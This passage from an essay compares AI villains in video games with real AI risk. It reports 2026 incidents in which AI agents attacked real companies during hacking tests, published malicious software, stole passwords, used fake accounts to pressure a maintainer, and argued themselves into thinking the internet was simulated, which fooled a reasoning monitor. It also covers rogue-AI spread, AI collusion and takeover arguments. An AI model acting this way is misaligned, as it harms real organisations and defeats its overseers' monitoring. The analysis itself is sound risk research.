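Grim stories don't necessarily make people feel powerless. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments on dystopian fiction. The researchers found no evidence that it reduced people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, but they did find that it made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence.

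That last result suggests a risk that the argument about complacency leaves out. A story in which force defeats the villain might make force seem like the natural response, rather than making people passive. Someone who believes that an AI can be beaten may also believe that force is the way to do it. However, the experiments weren't about AI, and being willing to justify violence on a questionnaire is very different from committing it.

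### How to test beatable bosses

An experiment could isolate the effect of a beatable boss by changing only the ending of a game. One group would destroy the AI, a second would escape and leave it running, and a third would find that nothing could stop it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people's views before and after they read a set of articles about AI, and the same design would suit this experiment. The players would need a third survey a few weeks later, since the views of Appel and Richter's readers changed most after a delay. Separate questions would have to cover whether an AI is likely to attack, whether people would win, and what the player would be willing to do about it now.

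Even a real effect might be hard to detect, because playing these games would have to make people think AI beatable, and that belief would have to make them careless about AI. Suppose that in a survey the correlation between playing and the belief is 0.20, as high as the one Bilandzic and colleagues found between absorption in stories and belief in a just world. Suppose also that the correlation between the belief and carelessness is 0.30. If the games affect carelessness only through the belief, the correlation between playing and carelessness is 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.06. A survey would need about 2,200 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that small. With 1,000 people, as in Young and Carpenter's study, the chance would be slightly less than half.

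## Could people defeat a misaligned AI?

Stories about beatable AI villains mislead people only if people could not beat a real one. Whether they could depends mainly on how capable the AI is. In 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' computers, and people dealt with them, although often late. An AI that had copied itself around the world would be much harder to stop, and stopping a superintelligence might be impossible. People could also lose control of their future to AI systems that never attack anybody.

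### The break-ins of 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 test runs. Staff started on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which the company's Claude models had broken into real organisations.

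All three happened during hacking tests called capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the exercises.

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its imaginary target, found a real company with a similar name on the internet, and attacked that instead. It did this in four runs, and in each it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on.

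Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling a made-up firm's staff to install a piece of software from PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. The software didn't exist, so Mythos 5 decided to publish something harmful under that name and wait for the firm to install it. To publish on PyPI, it needed an account, which required an email address. Getting an email address required a phone number, which cost money. Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting the money and failed, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems ran the software. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used passwords it stole there to get further into the company's systems.

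Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

In the remaining case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped after it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise.

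PyPI's automatic defences removed the harmful software after about an hour. There is little other sign that anybody fought back. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. SHODAN taunts the player over loudspeakers, but these agents did not announce themselves, and their maker learned of their actions months later by reading old files.

The search missed a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

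Finding the right explanation took even longer. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since it had told the models that they were offline. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a critic's complaint that the company also gave Congress this explanation, in a letter it later walked back. In September, Anthropic said that it had relied too much on what Claude claimed to believe. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to admit that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also restarted the research model that had stopped by itself, and it usually kept attacking, so its good behaviour may have been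 luck.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that July. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. AISI says that no harm resulted. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also attacked real targets in AISI's tests.

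AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would get hurt. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models. The models may have guessed that they were in simulations, but Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to excuse bad behaviour for that reason.

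People had most of the advantages in these incidents. Each Claude attack involved a single copy of the model, working on somebody else's computers for between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no attempt to hide and no goal beyond the exercise. An operator who had been watching could have ended the run, so in that sense present systems have the off-switch of fiction, but someone has to notice that it is needed. Models in tests also sometimes fail to stop when asked.

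Better monitoring should help. Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of the incidents, and those that watch an agent live and block its actions caught the behaviour reliably. Another kind, which reads an agent's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's argument that everything was simulated convinced it.

### Why the risk is low for now

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment as low, up from its previous rating of "very low", as a cybersecurity writer noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training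 of the models to behave well, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR's review was fairly brief and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. But the review's reasoning matters more here than its rating. Safeguards that work might keep people safe as AI improves, but if people are safe because the models aren't capable enough to do worse, they lose that protection as the models improve. Similarly, a player who wins an early level because the enemies are weak hasn't learned much about whether they can win the last level.

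Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic for METR, took a gloomier view of the same events. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

### A rogue AI on computers all over the world

A misaligned AI could be very hard to remove even if it weren't superintelligent. It might only need to copy itself, steal or rent computing power, and stay hidden for a few weeks. HADES escapes in a similar way after Aloy stabs it, but it leaves as a single character that Sylens can catch in one container, whereas a real program could leave thousands of copies behind.

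In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examines three extreme measures that one country could, in principle, take quickly and without anyone else's agreement: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and a specialised AI used against the rogue one.

The pulse would come from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons loose from the air, and their motion creates a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a very large area. No single explosion could cover the planet, so an attack on a global AI would take many of them. The pulses could damage hospital computers as well as those running the AI, and they might knock out the water supply while leaving a well-shielded data centre working. Another nuclear power might also think a war had begun.

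The internet has no main switch that people could use to shut it down. It consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that have agreed to carry one another's traffic, and a government can give orders only to those within its reach. A shutdown would also leave the AI's copies running. They would have trouble communicating, but so would the people trying to find them, and many payments and deliveries would stop. Any surviving copies could reconnect once the networks were restored.

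A specialised AI would do the least damage if it worked. People would build it for a single task, such as finding and deleting copies of the rogue AI, and give it no wider goals. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, Vision does something similar by shutting Ultron out of the internet. The defending program would have to be better at searching than the rogue AI was at hiding, and its makers would need good reason to trust it with access to the world's computers. They would probably have to build and test it before the emergency.

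All these measures have to be nearly perfect. Suppose an AI has 100,000 copies and a worldwide effort destroys 99.9 per cent of them, leaving 100. If the survivors can double in number every week, they need ten weeks to return to 100,000, because doubling ten times multiplies a number by 1,024. If the effort destroys only 90 per cent, they need less than four weeks. Unlike the last one per cent of a boss's health, which is the easiest to remove, the last one per cent of the copies would be the hardest to destroy, because the survivors would tend to be the best hidden.

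The number of copies can't keep doubling, because each one needs a powerful enough computer. A very large AI might run only in a few hundred data centres, which inspectors could visit. So the outcome depends heavily on how much hardware the AI needs, which nobody knows for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Vaccinators eradicated smallpox, which also spread by copying itself, but the virus couldn't learn where they were going next, as an AI might.

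### Who is attacking?

Video game players know who the enemy is, but a government under attack might not. RAND explored that situation in *Robot Insurgency*, an exercise its researchers ran four times. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and they had to recommend a response to an ongoing worldwide cyberattack.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that the players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or another suspect. A government that suspected China might threaten retaliation, but if the culprit was an AI, the government would need China's help to remove it from Chinese computers.

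About a week later in the story, according to RAND's full report, the players were told that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, which they had not worked out themselves. The agents had no known motives and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Many players then said that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They wanted faster ways to analyse an attack, sturdier power grids and similar systems, and a plan written in advance.

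These were four games, and the organisers decided beforehand how far the agents would spread, so the results can't show that a real outbreak would be unstoppable. They do show that the players felt they lacked the means to respond, and that being unable to identify the attacker hindered them before they could consider how to stop it. The players in the Washington exercise based on *AI 2027* had a clear warning and still thought they had lost.

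Whether people could defeat a misaligned AI may depend on how soon they detect it. Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), warns that efforts to contain an AI may fail if it gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The study also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. The delay did limited harm because the agent was only trying to finish an exercise, but an agent that had spent those months copying itself would be harder to contain.

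As in the games, a rogue AI of this kind would have weak points, because it would need electricity, chips and probably money, and people could win. But winning would take a long search by a great many people, as it did for the vaccinators. Most of the people searching would never see the AI, and no single hero could defeat it in a final confrontation.

### The case that people would lose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a war against a superintelligence would go much worse. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose for certain, and that the only safe course is not to build one. Their case runs roughly as follows:

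1. Nobody writes an AI's goals. Developers train a system until it behaves as they want, and they can't read its goals from the billions of numbers inside it.
2. Training is likely to produce goals that differ from the intended ones. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, for example, and they ended up inventing sweeteners with no energy in them.
3. With almost any such goals, a superintelligence would have use for the resources that people live on, and a reason to stop people from interfering.
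4. A conflict between people and a superintelligence would end in people's defeat.

Only the last step concerns beatable enemies. Nobody can describe how a fight with a misaligned AI would go, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people often confidently predict the outcome of a contest without knowing how it will unfold. A beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves, since anyone who could predict them would play as well as the program.

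They also think that people who imagine the fight will picture weapons they already know. An Aztec who saw Spanish ships arrive in 1519 might have counted the men on board and felt safe, not suspecting that the men carried sticks that killed at a distance. A superintelligence could think much faster than people and run many copies of itself, and it might find technologies that human scientists had missed. It would start without a body, but it could get people to act for it by paying, deceiving or persuading them, until it had machines of its own.

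The chess comparison leaves out that the two sides in a conflict may start with unequal forces. Even the best player in the world would probably lose to a decent amateur after starting with only a king and three pawns, because skill can't make up for every handicap. A new superintelligence might begin with very little, while people had the armies, the power stations and the ability to cut off its electricity. The Aztec comparison leaves out that the few hundred Spaniards fought alongside tens of thousands of soldiers from neighbouring peoples, and that smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population.

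These points show that people wouldn't be certain to lose, but they offer limited comfort. The Spanish won partly because they found local allies, and an AI could recruit some too. People are also steadily giving up their advantage in resources. Companies let AI agents write software, handle money and operate computers for hours at a time, so a superintelligence might start with far more resources than a king and three pawns represent.

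A superintelligence could also have blind spots, as the Go program KataGo does. But researchers found KataGo's by playing against an unchanging copy over and over, and a superintelligence that wanted to win would be unlikely to allow that.

### Could other AIs protect people?

Some critics accept that people would lose unaided but argue that they would have help from other AI. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He thinks it unlikely that the leading AI would become vastly more capable while everyone else's defences stayed much the same, as happens in the *AI 2027* story. If AI can design a deadly virus, he argues, somewhat weaker AI should be able to help people detect it and make vaccines, and AI that can find flaws in software can also help repair them. In games, too, the player rarely fights alone. In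 *Pragmata*, Hugh relies on Diana to open the robots' armour.

The defenders don't need to match the attacker if defence is easier or if there are many more of them, but they must be on people's side and tend to miss different attacks. Ten guards who each miss half of all attacks would together miss about one in 1,000 if their mistakes were independent (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), but would still miss half if they all missed the same ones.

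Evidence from current systems suggests that such mistakes often coincide. Anthropic's sabotage monitor, for example, kept missing the same half of its test attacks. A mixture of different systems should do better than that single monitor. But leading companies train their models in similar ways on similar text, and AISI found the same faulty excuses in models from several of these companies.

Another difficulty, which Yudkowsky raised in 2022, is that several superintelligences might find it easier to make a deal with one another than to keep fighting on behalf of people, who couldn't join the negotiations or check the result. This is speculative, and it assumes that the AIs already care more about other things than about the people they work for. It's therefore an objection to relying on untrustworthy defenders, not to having defenders at all.

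### Is there time to learn?

In response to the "first critical try" argument, Paul Christiano said that people could learn from failures of weaker systems before they faced a dangerous one. The incidents of 2026 provide a small test of that, because companies tried to learn from them.

People had some success. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. Anthropic now tests its models for the specific faults it found. When it rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic cautions that the newer models always said first, correctly, that they thought the exercise was a simulation. Their better results may not carry over to the real internet.

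The same incidents show how learning can go wrong. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, the company's first explanation was wrong, and it never found a single root cause in the models' training. These failures were not fatal because the systems were weak enough that people had several chances to understand them.

Learning also takes time, and AI may advance too quickly to leave much of it. Companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, so each generation of models could speed up work on the next. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. If a new generation arrives every few months and a company takes seven months to discover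 what the last one did, it will be learning about models it has already replaced.

### Can anyone test the argument?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that is trying to automate jobs with AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they object that Yudkowsky and Soares's case for certain defeat rests on analogies and stories, and that no observation of present AI seems able to count against it. Bad behavior by models confirms the theory, and a believer can explain good behavior by saying that the models are pretending or aren't yet capable enough for their real goals to show.

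To estimate how strong this objection is, suppose someone gives the theory a 50 per cent chance. Suppose too that a model would behave well in a given test 90 per cent of the time if the theory were true and 95 per cent of the time if it were false.

| What the model does | Chance if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Chance of the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well | 90% | 95% | 49% |
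| Behaves badly | 10% | 5% | 67% |

Good behaviour lowers the probability by only one point, because it is almost as likely under the theory as under its rival. The invented numbers support part of the complaint, since a supporter of the theory could watch well-behaved models for a long time without having to change their mind much. But many good results in varied tests would add up to evidence against the theory, especially where a pretending model would have a strong reason to stop. Researchers can also test some of the steps separately, for example by checking whether training tends to produce the goals its designers intended.

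Being hard to test also doesn't make a theory false. The opposite claim, that people could beat a superintelligence or would never need to, is also hard to test, because nobody has encountered one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu give good grounds for doubting anyone who is certain people would lose, but not for expecting them to win.

A superintelligence that was free to act and determined to defeat people would probably succeed. The best replies are about how people might avoid that situation, by having trustworthy AIs on their side or by correcting weaker systems first. Game designers give antagonists weak points, and players second attempts and a fair chance, for the player's sake, so people would have no good reason to expect any of these from a real superintelligence. People might still win, but most of the important decisions would come before the fight, as they do in the Cambridge version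 of *Civilization V*.

### Losing without a battle

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI acting against them or even wanting power. This could happen little by little, as AI takes over the work that those institutions now need people to do.

The argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people. Some are deliberate, such as elections, laws and customers' choices. Others exist because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers, so they have to pay them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator can fall if enough of them refuse to cooperate. Culture has spread mostly through people, so beliefs and customs that ruined everyone who adopted them have tended to die out.

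AI weakens this dependence without an attack, as people make a series of sensible decisions to give it more work. A bank might let an AI system handle small loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, then large loans, and then the bank's investments. A rival that kept its human staff would charge more and lose customers, so it would adopt AI too. After some years, nobody at either bank could do the work without the AI or explain most of its decisions.

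Governments could also come to depend less on workers. Suppose 80 per cent of a country's tax revenue comes from people's wages and spending. A general strike would ruin the government within months, so it has to listen to workers. If automated companies supplied 80 per cent of the revenue instead, the government could survive the strike. Some oil-rich states already work a little like this, since rulers who can live off oil revenue need their citizens' consent less.

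Kulveit and colleagues think the changes would reinforce one another. Companies that no longer relied on workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and AI systems that produced most of the news and entertainment could shape what voters wanted. People normally use one institution to correct another, for instance by voting for stricter rules on business, but that would be harder if they were losing influence over all of them at once.

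If every system does what its owner wants, where is the misalignment? One answer is that power would end up with a few humans, the owners, rather than with none. That would be bad for everyone else, but it is a more familiar problem. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would constrain the owners too. A director who overruled the company's AI to protect human interests would lose out to directors who didn't, and might eventually own the company without really running it.

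One objection is that obedient AI systems could help people notice the drift and resist it. Someone could ask an assistant which laws were weakening voters and what to do about them. People might also keep their votes, and keep their income through shares in automated companies or payments from the state. These remedies could work, but only if people used their power while they still had it. Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on history and reasoning about incentives, because no society has yet automated most of its work. They show that people could lose power in this way, but not how likely it is or how long it would take.

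Among games about AI, *Universal Paperclips* comes closest to depicting gradual disempowerment, since its humans hand over more and more of their affairs to a helpful machine. But that machine has a plan and turns on them, while gradual disempowerment involves no boss to fight and no plan to uncover. Each separate system would still have an off-switch, but pressing it would close a bank or a power company that people relied on, and a competitor would soon take its place.

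People who dislike how things are going still have a kind of second chance, because they can change course at the next election or the one after. Nobody could do that after losing to a superintelligence. But each attempt would be harder than the last, since voters would have less to bargain with, whereas the player in most games grows stronger towards the end.
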